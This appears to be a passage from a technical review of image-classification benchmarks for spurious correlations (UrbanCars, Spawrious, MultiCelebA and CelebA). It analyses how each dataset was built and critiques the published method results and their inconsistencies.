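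Each class in UrbanCars has the same number of training images. In Waterbirds, about 77% of training images belong to one class, so a model can raise its average accuracy by favouring that class. A model cannot gain accuracy this way on UrbanCars, which makes a drop on conflicting images easier to attribute to the cues.

### How many test images, and whose copy

The paper reports 500 images per split for the validation and test sets. This is more likely to mean 500 per class than 500 in total, the literal reading, because 500 images can't be divided evenly into eight groups. With 500 per class, each group has 125 images, which is also the group size in Alavi's rebuilt version.

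With 125 images in a group, each image accounts for 0.8 percentage points of that group's accuracy. Li and colleagues compute the gaps from cells that combine the two classes, so each image there accounts for 0.4 points. On the literal reading, both values would double. A difference of one or two points in worst-group accuracy between methods can therefore result from one or two images in a single run.

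Li and colleagues released the code that builds UrbanCars but not the images, which they could not redistribute because Places does not own the copyright to its photographs. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the three source collections and run the code. This makes it easy to generate versions with other correlation strengths, but two laboratories may have different images if their source files, segmentation results or random draws differ. Comparisons are safest within one paper, where every method was presumably run on the same copy.

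### Swapping one cue and keeping the rest

Compositing's main advantage is that it allows the exact edits that the flip rate depends on. An experimenter can replace a cow with a stop sign and change only the pixels that either object covers. With ordinary photographs, the experimenter would have to find a second picture that differs in only one respect, or use an image generator to repaint the region and hope that nothing else changes. The separate layers of a composite also provide exact masks of the pixels belonging to each cue.

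In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used this to follow a cue through the layers of a network. They wanted to know how deep they could still cancel the cue's effect by changing only the part of the internal representation that corresponds to the cue's location in the image.

For every test they made a pair of images with the same car. One had the cue, and in the other they had removed the cue or replaced it with a random draw. They kept only pairs in which this lowered the model's score for the class it had originally predicted by more than a set threshold. Both images then went through the same network. At a chosen layer $l$, Wang and Lu took the internal values at the cue's location from the image without the cue, inserted them into the computation for the image with the cue, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the result as

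$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}(x)}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')}$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is its partner without the cue, $z_c$ is the score for the predicted class $c$, and $z_c^{(l)}$ is that score after the replacement at layer $l$. A value of 1 means that the local replacement has the same effect as taking the cue out of the image. A value of 0 means that it has no effect on the score. When $W_l$ falls below a threshold and stays there for several consecutive layers, Wang and Lu speak of "lock-in".

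A second measure, locality, is the share of the difference between the two computations that still lies within the cue's region. It measures how far traces of the cue have spread, but not whether they affect the prediction.

The UrbanCars results cover two architectures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring parts of the image step by step. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and can combine information from any of them in every layer.

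| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which locality fell before $W_l$ did | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Pairs with stable lock-in | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Median depth of lock-in, as a fraction of the network | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Middle half of the lock-in depths | 0.57 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.71 |

In most pairs, traces of the cue spread beyond its own region first, and the local replacement stopped working about two thirds of the way through the network. The figures for Waterbirds were similar, with slightly earlier lock-in (0.61 and 0.57). The UrbanCars figures combine background and object cues, so they do not show whether one locks in sooner.

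The paper's title also says that classifiers keep using cues after their removal, which is easy to misread. Removing a cue from the image itself eliminates its effect, and $W_l$ uses that case as its standard of comparison. When the cue is removed at a later layer, the influence that earlier layers have already passed to other locations remains. Wang and Lu define lock-in narrowly, as the point after which a change at the cue's original location no longer cancels its effect. Some of this spread is expected, since both architectures mix information across the image as depth increases. The car's own features presumably spread in the same way, so lock-in does not show that a cue is spurious.

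They used this finding to build a correction, Evidence Reset. It predicts a suitable layer for each image, usually before lock-in, and replaces the values in the cue's region with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Averaged over the two architectures, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 77.3%, compared with 73.9% when they used the best single layer for all images and 47.7% for ERM. Accuracy on aligned images was 96.5%, compared with 98.3% for ERM. The improvement over a single layer is evidence that the best layer varies from image to image. But the method needs a mask of the cue at test time and matched pairs in training, and few datasets other than composites can provide both exactly.

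Wang and Lu also report the normalised cue residual, which is the distance between a method's prediction and the prediction without the cue, divided by the same distance for the original model. Evidence Reset scored 0.17, GroupDRO 0.70 and JTT 0.74. Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues designed to handle several shortcuts at once, scored 0.60. On this measure, the established methods leave most of the cue's effect in place even where they raise worst-group accuracy considerably. The scale needs some caution because an unmodified ERM model should score exactly 1 by the stated definition, but Wang and Lu report 0.92. Their main results also lack separate accuracies for misleading backgrounds and misleading objects, so they cannot reveal a whac-a-mole effect.

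Results are hard to compare across papers, as the ERM figures show. Wang and Lu's 47.7% is more than twice the 20.0% that Alavi got for ERM on a rebuilt UrbanCars. Part of the difference may come from the transformer in Wang and Lu's average, and part from tuning or from the separately built copies of the dataset. These causes can't be separated using the published figures.

### What direct placement costs

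The second object in UrbanCars is always on the right, always about the same size and never in front of the car. A method that cropped or blanked out the right-hand quarter of the picture would remove the object cue completely without learning anything about objects. The same crop would be much less effective in a street scene where a sign can appear anywhere. This weakness is greater in the MNIST variants, since a fixed half of the Multi-Color MNIST background has one flat colour.

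Pasting also leaves edges, but every image has them, so their presence does not predict the class. The car outlines come from a network's predictions and may include a thin border of the original photograph, and car windows can show some of the original scene. If pickup trucks were more often photographed on gravel and sedans on asphalt, these remnants would be a third, unlabelled cue. Like the blue tint in the Waterbirds example, they would still predict the class in the balanced test set.

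Stanford Cars doesn't label models as urban or country, so Li and colleagues assigned the classes themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. Compact SUVs such as the BMW X3 and the Hyundai Tucson, which are common in cities, count as country cars. The Aston Martin V8 Vantage is an urban car as a coupe and a country car as a convertible, which looks like a mistake. One model out of 68 should have little effect on the results. But the core feature in UrbanCars is Li and colleagues' own division of car models, so a few of a classifier's errors may reflect that division rather than a shortcut.

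## Images generated from text prompts: Spawrious

Designers can also control a cue with a text-to-image model. They describe an object and its surroundings, and the model generates both together, so the image has no pasted edges and the object is not always in the same place. However, the designer controls only the description, and the image may not match it.

Lynch and colleagues generated the Spawrious images from text prompts. The dataset has 152,064 images of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six locations (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). The breed is the label and the location is the spurious attribute. They chose dog breeds because dogs look alike, which keeps the task from being trivial, and used four classes so that random guessing gives only 25% accuracy.

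### From prompt to picture

The program makes each image in four steps:

1. It fills in a prompt template with a fur colour (black, brown, white or unspecified), a breed, a pose (sitting, running or unspecified), a location and a time of day. Fixed style words such as "hyperrealistic" and "close up" follow.
2. Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, draws the picture.
3. ViT-GPT2, an image-captioning model, writes a short description of the picture.
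4. The program discards the picture if the caption lacks the required keywords.

The time-of-day list has six entries, one of them a duplicate, so each pair of breed and location has 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 prompts. A full set has 3,168 images per pair, or 44 per prompt, and two such sets for all 24 pairs give the total of 152,064 images. Every pair gets the same prompts equally often, so fur colour, pose and time of day shouldn't predict the breed if Stable Diffusion follows the prompts.

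The location in a Spawrious prompt includes objects as well as terrain. In the code that Lynch and colleagues released, the beach prompt describes a dog playing fetch with a pier and ocean behind it. The snow prompt adds a cabin and a snowball, and the desert prompt adds cactuses. A classifier could detect the cabin, the snowball or the white ground, and the accuracy scores don't show which, because the snow prompt always includes all three.

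The caption filter is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes checking for important keywords, such as "dog", but the code checks only for "dog". A labrador generated in place of a corgi would pass, and so would a corgi in front of a green blur instead of a jungle.

### One-to-one: each breed has its own location

Write $S$ for the location, $C$ for the breed, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for an indicator that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a one-to-one (O2O) challenge there are as many locations $s_i$ as breeds $c_i$, and for every $i$

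$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}(\mathbb{1}[S=s_i],\,\mathbb{1}[C=c_i]) > 0, \qquad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}(\mathbb{1}[S=s_i],\,\mathbb{1}[C=c_i]) < 0$$

In training, each breed has a typical location that no other breed shares. The rest of its images show a generic location common to all four breeds, which is the beach in O2O-Hard. The table gives the locations the paper lists for the hard version of each kind of challenge.

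| Breed | O2O-Hard, typical in training | O2O-Hard, test | M2M-Hard, training | M2M-Hard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle | mountain | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain | snow | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow | desert | mountain, desert | beach, snow |
| Corgi | desert | jungle | mountain, desert | beach, snow |

In the O2O-Hard test set, every breed appears in a location that was typical of another breed in training. A classifier that used only the location, and guessed the breed when the location was a beach, would score 94% in training and 0% at test.

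The training data are divided into two *training environments*, labelled parts that differ in the strength of the correlation. In one, 97% of each breed's images have the typical location, and in the other 87%. The dog's appearance predicts the breed equally well in both environments but the location doesn't, so a method that compares them has evidence that the location is spurious. The generic images, about 508 per breed across both environments, also help because their location doesn't predict the breed.

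O2O-Medium departs slightly from this pattern. Its test corgis appear on snow, which no training image shows, so their background is unfamiliar but isn't associated with another breed. Mountains, the typical location for its bulldogs, don't appear in the test set, so the test correlation between bulldogs and mountains is undefined.

### Many-to-many: two breeds share two locations

In a many-to-many (M2M) challenge, the breeds form two sets $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{C}_2$, and the locations form two sets $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$. For $j = 1, 2$,

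$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}(\mathbb{1}[S\in\mathcal{S}_j],\,\mathbb{1}[C\in\mathcal{C}_j]) = 1, \qquad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}(\mathbb{1}[S\in\mathcal{S}_j],\,\mathbb{1}[C\in\mathcal{C}_j]) = -1$$

In M2M-Hard, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beach and snow in training, and labradors and corgis only on mountain and desert. The test swaps the two sets of locations. Each breed has equal numbers of images in its two locations, so in the pooled training data

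$$P(\text{bulldog} \mid \text{beach}) = P(\text{dachshund} \mid \text{beach}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The beach therefore narrows the answer to two breeds but doesn't indicate which one. A classifier that used only the location would be right half the time in training. To do better, it has to look at the dog, but it could still use the location to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance only to tell a bulldog from a dachshund within that pair. This rule would classify every training image correctly but get every test image wrong, because it would label a bulldog in the desert as either a labrador or a corgi.

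In the training images, the correlation between location set and breed pair is perfect, so there are no conflicting images for a method to find or give more weight. Comparing environments doesn't help either, because the correlation is perfect in both. The environments can differ in which of the two locations each breed appears in. A method that keeps whatever predicts the label reliably in every environment would therefore keep "beach or snow" as a sign of a bulldog or dachshund.

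Anything that favours the dog over the location in M2M must therefore come from outside these labels, such as the network's pretraining or a preference for some kinds of features over others. A low score means that the method and pretrained network together failed to recognise the dog independently of the location. It is weaker evidence that the method misused the training data, because those data could not show whether the label depends on the dog or the location.

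### Two versions of M2M-Hard

Lynch and colleagues offer the Spawrious images for download, so laboratories can train on identical pictures, unlike with UrbanCars. Laboratories may still run different tests under the same name, because the names of the many-to-many challenges in the released code don't match those in the paper.

| Locations of the two breed pairs in training | Name in the paper's list of splits | Name in the code |
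|---|---|---|
| dirt and jungle / snow and beach | M2M-Easy | m2m_hard |
| desert and mountain / dirt and jungle | M2M-Medium | m2m_easy |
| beach and snow / mountain and desert | M2M-Hard | m2m_medium |

The paper describes M2M-Hard inconsistently. Lynch and colleagues illustrate an error in M2M-Hard with a test image of a bulldog on snow that the model called a labrador, and they note that labradors were paired with snow in training. This matches the code's version of M2M-Hard, but the paper's own list puts bulldogs on snow in training and never at test. The list may therefore have the names wrong, in which case the published M2M-Hard scores are for dirt and jungle against snow and beach. The structure is the same either way, but the choice of locations has a large effect on accuracy.

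The code also swaps the locations of paired breeds between environments. If bulldogs are on the beach and dachshunds on snow in the first environment, the locations are reversed in the second. Each environment alone ties every breed to a single location, so the many-to-many pattern appears only when the two are pooled. For M2M-Hard, the paper's list instead puts both breeds of a pair in the same location within each environment.

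### How the difficulty levels were set

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well a standard ERM classifier performed on each split, and say they have no theoretical explanation for the differences. O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard are the splits they used in early experiments. They found the other four splits with a random search of 20 trials for each kind of challenge.

The order of difficulty of the M2M benchmarks depends on the network. With ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, ERM's accuracy falls from 72.5% on M2M-Easy to 51.4% on M2M-Medium and 47.0% on M2M-Hard. With the larger ResNet-50, M2M-Medium is harder than M2M-Hard for ERM and for two of the five other methods.

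Choosing splits by ERM's score may also put ERM at a slight disadvantage. If a split counts as hard partly because ERM happened to do badly on it, other methods will tend to score higher on it even if they are no better in general. This applies less to M2M-Hard, which did not come from the search.

### The 2023 results

Lynch and colleagues compared ERM and GroupDRO with four methods that use training environments:

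- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.
- CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features.
- CausIRL, which has a causal motivation, penalises a distance between mixtures of features from different environments.
- MMD-AAE penalises differences between whole feature distributions and trains an adversarial autoencoder alongside.

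They report average accuracy on the test set. The figures below are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| IRM | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
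| CausIRL | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% |

Every method scored 98 to 99% on data distributed like the training set. The best result on M2M-Hard was 68.9%, for CausIRL, which is about 30 points lower than the same network's accuracy on familiar combinations.

CORAL and CausIRL did best overall, averaging about 77% over the six challenges, compared with 70.2% for ERM. GroupDRO's lead over ERM on M2M-Hard is only 2.2 points. The paper gives ERM's spread there as ±0.04, which probably means 4 points, so this lead may be noise. GroupDRO also had limited group information, because DomainBed, the software used in the paper, treats each environment as one group. GroupDRO therefore balanced the two environments without singling out any combination of breed and location.

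Some of the method rankings change with the backbone (the pretrained network that a method starts from). MMD-AAE was the best method on average with ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but it was level with ERM with ResNet-50. A claim that one family of methods suits Spawrious therefore needs results from more than one backbone.

Their model selection also limits the comparison. They chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which avoids using group labels. But if every method scores 98 to 99% there, the differences between candidate settings are small and may be a poor guide to test performance. They also tuned only on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard and reused those settings for the other challenges of the same kind.

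Lynch and colleagues cite ERM's confusions on O2O-Hard as evidence that the errors come from the location. The most common error was classifying a dachshund as a labrador. Test dachshunds are on snow, where labradors typically appear in training, so a model that relies on location would be expected to make this error. But dachshunds might also look more like labradors than like the other breeds. Comparing the same breeds in a neutral location would help separate these explanations, and the dataset has the images for it.

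### Later results and stronger networks

In 2026, Alavi tested several methods on O2O-Hard and M2M-Hard with a pretrained ResNet-50 and reported worst-group accuracy, where each combination of breed and location in the test set is a group. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | O2O-Hard, worst group | M2M-Hard, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1% ± 4.1 | 34.1% ± 2.3 |
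| JTT | 53.7% ± 4.5 | 26.6% ± 4.9 |
| DFR | 71.9% ± 1.2 | 44.1% ± 1.9 |
| GroupDRO | 80.1% ± 3.6 | 40.2% ± 1.3 |
| MD-PEEL | 73.2% ± 3.5 | 46.5% ± 1.6 |

MD-PEEL is Alavi's own method. It looks for what a model's mistakes have in common, uses an image generator to repaint that part of the training images, and retrains the model on the edited images.

ERM's 34.1% is its worst-group accuracy and the 58.7% from 2023 is an average, so the difference does not show that ERM got worse. MD-PEEL averaged 75.2% on M2M-Hard, nearly 29 points above its worst-group accuracy. On O2O-Hard, it averaged 89.1% and GroupDRO averaged 89.3%.

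Even the averages may not be comparable across the two papers. Alavi built the splits with the official code, so this version of M2M-Hard sets dirt and jungle against snow and beach. One cue that MD-PEEL identified there was a "lush, tropical background", which fits the jungle.

GroupDRO gained 25 points over ERM on O2O-Hard but only 6 on M2M-Hard. The group sizes may explain the difference. Alavi defined GroupDRO's groups by breed and location. In O2O-Hard, the four beach groups are small, and only the dog in their images indicates the breed, so giving these groups more weight pushes the model towards using the dog. In M2M-Hard, all eight training groups are the same size and aligned.

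JTT has the same problem on M2M-Hard. The training set has no conflicting images, so the images that JTT's first model gets wrong, and that JTT then repeats, are presumably badly drawn or unusual dogs. JTT scored below ERM, but the scores varied too much across the three runs to establish that it does harm. DFR's 10-point gain is harder to explain, because Alavi took the balanced data for retraining from the same training set. DFR's penalty on the last layer's weights may have helped.

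Unlike the other methods, MD-PEEL can generate images of a bulldog in front of scenery that no training bulldog has, so it can supply some of the missing conflicting images. Even so, it leads DFR by only 2.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero with three runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from training, because every M2M test group has 3,168 images and the choice of test images therefore adds less than one point of sampling error.

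Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024) also test on Spawrious in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*. They train two models side by side, assume the first will learn the shortcut, and penalise the second for being sensitive to the same features. They claim state-of-the-art results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but only comparable ones on Spawrious. They measure average and worst-group accuracy, and one of their backbones is ViT-H-14, a very large transformer.

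The 2023 paper gives some reason to doubt that a more modern architecture is enough to do well on Spawrious. Lynch and colleagues found that ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer with broader pretraining, scored 45.0% on M2M-Hard with ERM, close to ResNet-18's 47.0% and well below ResNet-50's 58.7%. One transformer from that period doesn't settle how current pretrained models would do. The example script in the official repository now trains only a final layer on top of frozen models such as SigLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. Spawrious scores therefore need to be reported with the backbone, as well as the metric and the locations.

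### Is many-to-many a new structure?

Lynch and colleagues say that many-to-many correlations have a qualitatively different structure and that no combination of one-to-one correlations can express them. Their definitions do not support the second, stronger claim. Suppose we match bulldogs with beach, dachshunds with snow, labradors with mountain and corgis with desert in M2M-Hard. The correlation between each breed and its matched location is $+1/3$ over the pooled training data and $-1/3$ at test. The dataset therefore meets the formal condition for a one-to-one challenge, but it breaks a further rule that they followed when building the one-to-one datasets, that no two breeds share a typical location.

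If each pair of breeds counts as one class and each pair of locations as one background type, M2M-Hard becomes a version of Waterbirds with a correlation strength of 100%. It adds a second task, distinguishing the two breeds within each class, which the background cannot solve. Unlike in Waterbirds, the network has to learn something about the object but can still rely on the background for half of the decision. A model can therefore learn real dog features, reach high training accuracy, and still fail completely when the locations swap.

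The published comparison does not show whether the many-to-many structure is harder in itself, because the two designs also use different locations and different shares of conflicting images. About 8% of the one-to-one training images show the generic location, whereas the many-to-many challenges have no conflicting images. With ResNet-50, ERM did better on M2M-Easy (83.8%) than on any one-to-one challenge. Its accuracy varied by about 31 points among the three many-to-many challenges, which all have the same structure, so the pairing of breeds and locations evidently matters a great deal. Using the same four locations and the same share of generic images in both designs could isolate the effect of structure.

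Because the location is the only spurious attribute in either design, neither can reveal a whac-a-mole effect.

### Checks on the generated images

Lynch and colleagues describe only one check on image content, the caption filter. They report no human review of the labels and no estimate of how often Stable Diffusion generated the wrong breed or location. Alavi's audits were also automatic and covered the edits made by MD-PEEL.

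The accuracy figures are some indirect evidence that the generator drew the requested breeds. In the many-to-many challenges, location cannot separate the two breeds of a pair, yet every method scored 98 to 99% on data like the training set. The methods could not have scored this high if the generator had often drawn a random breed instead of the requested one. A consistent mistake, such as drawing every corgi with the features of another breed, would not lower the scores, because a classifier could learn those features just as well.

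They give less information about the locations. A "snow" picture with hardly any snow would still be labeled as snow. As a test image, it would be easier than intended because the misleading cue would be faint. If this happened often, the test would overstate how robust a model is.

An unplanned cue could have the same effect. The prompts balance fur colour and pose across breeds, but Stable Diffusion may not follow them equally well for every breed. If it made most dachshunds brown regardless of the prompt, or placed bulldogs closer to the viewer, a classifier could learn this cue in training, and the cue would still predict breed after the locations changed. Reviewers could measure such differences by recording the breed, location, fur colour and size of the dog in a random sample of images from each of the 24 pairs.

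## Photographs selected by their annotations: MultiCelebA and MetaShift

Designers can also build a benchmark by selecting from a large collection of photographs in which annotators have already recorded many properties. They pick one property as the label and choose the training images so that other properties predict it. The images are real, so there are no pasted edges and no generator that might ignore its prompt. But designers control only the properties they select on. Other properties may already be correlated with the label, and the selection can strengthen those correlations.

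### How MultiCelebA was built

CelebA has annotations for 40 attributes of each face. In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) used high cheekbones as the label and gender and age as the spurious attributes. They removed images from CelebA's training set until both attributes had a correlation strength of 95.3%. In the resulting dataset, MultiCelebA, most people with high cheekbones are young women and most with low cheekbones are older men.

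| Gender | Age | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 44,582 young women | 16,220 older men | 90.8% |
| aligned | conflicting | 2,200 older women | 800 young men | 4.5% |
| conflicting | aligned | 2,200 young men | 800 older women | 4.5% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 110 older men | 40 young women | 0.22% |

Within each class, gender and age are almost exactly independent, even if they are related in CelebA as a whole. The group sizes follow the product rule, since 4.7% of 4.7% is 0.22%. The classes are unequal in size, with high cheekbones in 73% of the training images, so Kim and colleagues average the two classes within each cell of the aligned/conflicting grid.

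The MultiCelebA paper gives two accounts of how gender and age were chosen as the spurious attributes. According to the main text, an empirical analysis identified them as strongly correlated with the label. According to the appendix, gender and age were picked first, high cheekbones was then chosen as the label, and a network was then tested to check that it would use the two attributes. By the appendix's account, gender and age are not necessarily the strongest cues among CelebA's 40 attributes.

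### Checking that a network learns the attribute

An annotated attribute can predict the label without any network learning to use it, as happened with digit position in Biased MNIST. A benchmark built from annotations may therefore contain fewer shortcuts than labelled attributes, and a method would seem to prevent reliance on an attribute that networks don't use anyway.

Kim and colleagues addressed this with a check adapted from earlier work by Scimeca and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 only on images in which gender and age both align with the cheekbones label, so the network could fit the labels equally well by learning any of the three. They then tested it on images where the three vary independently and compared its predictions with each attribute. The predictions matched gender and age better than they matched cheekbones.

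This shows which cue the network prefers when all of them predict the label perfectly, but not how much it uses each one at 95.3%, when some training images contradict it. The accuracies of an ERM model trained on the actual benchmark measure that more directly. The model learned both shortcuts, and gender was the stronger. It scored 98.2% when both attributes were aligned, 89.2% when only age conflicted and 58.2% when only gender did. A misleading gender therefore lowered accuracy by 40 points and a misleading age by 9. But when gender already conflicted, a misleading age lowered accuracy by another 39 points, to 19.0%, far below chance.

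### Results on MultiCelebA

Kim and colleagues ran their own method and ten existing ones, including ERM and simple reweighting. The methods that use group labels in training received labels for both gender and age. The figures below are means over three runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | Both aligned | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
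| ERM | no | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| LfF | no | 79.8% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| JTT | no | 76.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 51.9% | 64.7% |
| DebiAN | no | 64.4% | 63.6% | 49.8% | 45.5% | 55.8% |
| Upsampling | yes | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| Upweighting | yes | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| SUBG | yes | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
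| LISA | yes | 82.8% | 83.2% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| DFR | yes | 91.3% | 83.6% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 62.5% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | yes | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.9% |

Upsampling shows the model small groups more often, upweighting gives their loss more weight, and LISA trains on blends of images from different groups. Kim and colleagues designed their own method to handle several shortcuts. It treats the cells of the grid as competing objectives and tries to improve them together, and it is included here as a reference point.

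Two of the published averages don't match the accuracies in their rows. The four ERM accuracies average 66.2%, not 63.8%, and the four JTT accuracies average 63.5%, not 64.7%. JTT's average is therefore slightly below ERM's, not slightly above it as published. In the same paper, JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 83.8%.

JTT also shows the pattern that researchers look for as a sign of the whac-a-mole effect. Its in-distribution accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 97.0% for ERM. Its gender gap was -13.6 points, much narrower than ERM's -38.8, but its age gap was -17.9, wider than ERM's -7.8. As with JTT on UrbanCars, part of the wider age gap may arise because gender no longer offsets a misleading age, and not because JTT uses age more. In the grid, when gender already misleads, a misleading age lowers JTT's accuracy by 13 points, a third of the drop for ERM.

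LfF, which switched from one colour to the other on Multi-Color MNIST, did much better here. It no longer lost anything when gender was misleading, and it lost about 8 points when age was misleading, whether or not gender was aligned. This may be partly because the two MNIST colours differ in strength (0.99 and 0.95), while gender and age do not. The trade-off was an 18-point loss where both attributes are aligned.

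Kim and colleagues conclude from DebiAN's results that it partly removed the age shortcut but left the gender shortcut in place. The runs varied too much to support that conclusion. DebiAN's in-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation of 34.1 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

They also say that DFR did worse than ERM on images where only gender conflicts and on images where both attributes conflict. Their figures support only the first claim, since DFR scored 28.5% where both attributes conflict and ERM scored 19.0%. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to take its balanced data from the training set, where the smallest group has 40 images. Balancing the eight groups at that size leaves 320 images, which the ERM network had already been trained on and may have memorised.

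SUBG uses the same 320 images but trains the whole network on them, and its four accuracies are within 1.3 points of one another. Its in-distribution accuracy is 80.3%, only 3 points below GroupDRO's, compared with 71.1% on UrbanCars, where it had 80 images. The accuracy SUBG loses depends heavily on how many images the rarest group contains.

GroupDRO scored about 4 points below upweighting, the simpler method, on images where both attributes conflict. Kim and colleagues tracked GroupDRO's group weights and found that the smallest groups lost weight during training. The network quickly fits 40 or 110 images, their training loss drops, and GroupDRO shifts weight to other groups even though test error on the small ones remains high. A strong penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues had used to prevent this, did not work as intended here. The explanation fits the recorded weights,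 but the 4-point difference is uncertain because upweighting's score varied by 3.6 points between runs.

With training labels for both attributes, most methods reached between 78% and 81%, and their accuracies were fairly even across the grid. Single-shortcut methods that can use such labels can therefore still help when there are two shortcuts. Without training labels, the results ranged from 56% to 76%, but Kim and colleagues still used group labels to tune every method except ERM by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

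### A third and fourth attribute

Kim and colleagues then scored the same kind of models on finer groups, adding a slightly open mouth as a third attribute and smiling as a fourth. The methods still had labels only for gender and age. Each added attribute had to correlate with the label without duplicating one already chosen.

| Attributes that conflict | ERM | GroupDRO | Kim and colleagues' method |
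|---|---|---|---|
| gender, age | 19.0% | 74.6% | 82.6% |
| gender, age, mouth | 11.1% | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| gender, age, mouth, smiling | 6.0% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

GroupDRO looks reasonably robust when it is scored on two attributes. When the mouth and smile also point to the wrong class, it misclassifies about 70% of the images, which is worse than guessing. The photographs already contained these two extra cues, but scoring on the two-attribute grid did not show their effect.

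The third attribute is a weaker cue than the first two. Images that conflict on gender and age make up 0.22% of the training set, and those that conflict on gender, age and mouth make up 0.07%. About a third of the images that conflict on the first two therefore also conflict on the mouth, whereas only about one in twenty would at a strength of 95.3%.

It is less clear whether mitigation increased the reliance on the mouth. When the mouth was added to the grid, average accuracy over all cells fell by about 5 points for GroupDRO, upsampling, SUBG and LISA, and by at most 2.4 for ERM. A whac-a-mole effect would produce this difference, but ERM already made so many errors because of gender that the mouth could cause fewer new ones. Separate accuracies for images where only the mouth misleads would help to settle this, but the paper reports only the average and the accuracy for the cell where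 every spurious attribute conflicts with the label.

Smiling may not be a spurious attribute here. A smile lifts the cheeks, and the annotators judged cheekbones from the photograph. If they tended to mark smiling faces as having high cheekbones, the label partly records smiling, and a model that used the smile would be reproducing their judgement rather than taking a shortcut. The same applies, more weakly, to an open mouth. This objection applies less to gender and age, so the results for those two attributes alone are safer to rely on.

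Selecting photographs by their annotations also quickly leaves too few images. Kim and colleagues report that even with 40 annotated attributes, it is hard to find many more than four that meet their conditions, and that some groups in the test set end up containing no images.

### Several cues in ordinary CelebA

The usual CelebA task, telling blond from non-blond hair, treats gender as the only spurious attribute. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) examines seven: gender, absence of a beard, heavy makeup, lipstick, youth, pale skin and a big nose. The following shares are calculated from its image counts for the first six.

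| Attribute | Share of blond people, test set | Share of non-blond people, test set | Share of non-blond people, training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 94.0% | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| No beard | 98.7% | 80.7% | 61.4% |
| Lipstick | 81.5% | 41.1% | 2.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 67.4% | 33.0% | 2.1% |
| Young | 83.6% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Pale skin | 7.0% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

(The published training counts for "young" have their labels swapped, and the table corrects this.)

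All six attributes are more common among blond people, so several cues predict hair colour. But Le and colleagues must have trained on a selection of CelebA that omits nearly all non-blond women. Women make up fewer than 3% of the non-blond people in the training set in the last column, compared with just over half in the test set, even though the paper says that CelebA's official splits have the same distribution. The omission turns a one-sided correlation between gender and hair colour into a very strong one in both classes.

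Other papers use still other versions of CelebA, so the name alone in a results table doesn't identify the training data. *HSFM* (2026) uses a class-balanced version with 12,426 non-blond women in the training set, eight times as many as the 1,558 in Le and colleagues' version. It also uses a further subsample, CelebA\*, designed to have two minority groups instead of one.

The seven attributes are also far from independent shortcuts. In Le and colleagues' training set, 1,558 non-blond people are women and 1,561 wear lipstick, presumably mostly the same people. ERM's test accuracy on non-blond people was 78.5% for women, 79.4% for lipstick wearers and 79.6% for people with heavy makeup, which may well be one result measured three times. ERM's accuracy of 42.3% for blond people with beards is based on only 64 test images, and nearly all of those people are presumably among the 285 blond men.

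Pale skin illustrates the objection that a labelled attribute may not be a shortcut. It lowered ERM's accuracy on non-blond people by 5 points and raised it on blond people by 2. A shortcut would shift accuracy in the same directions, but these effects are small compared with those of gender, which changed accuracy by 20 points for non-blond people and 49 for blond people.

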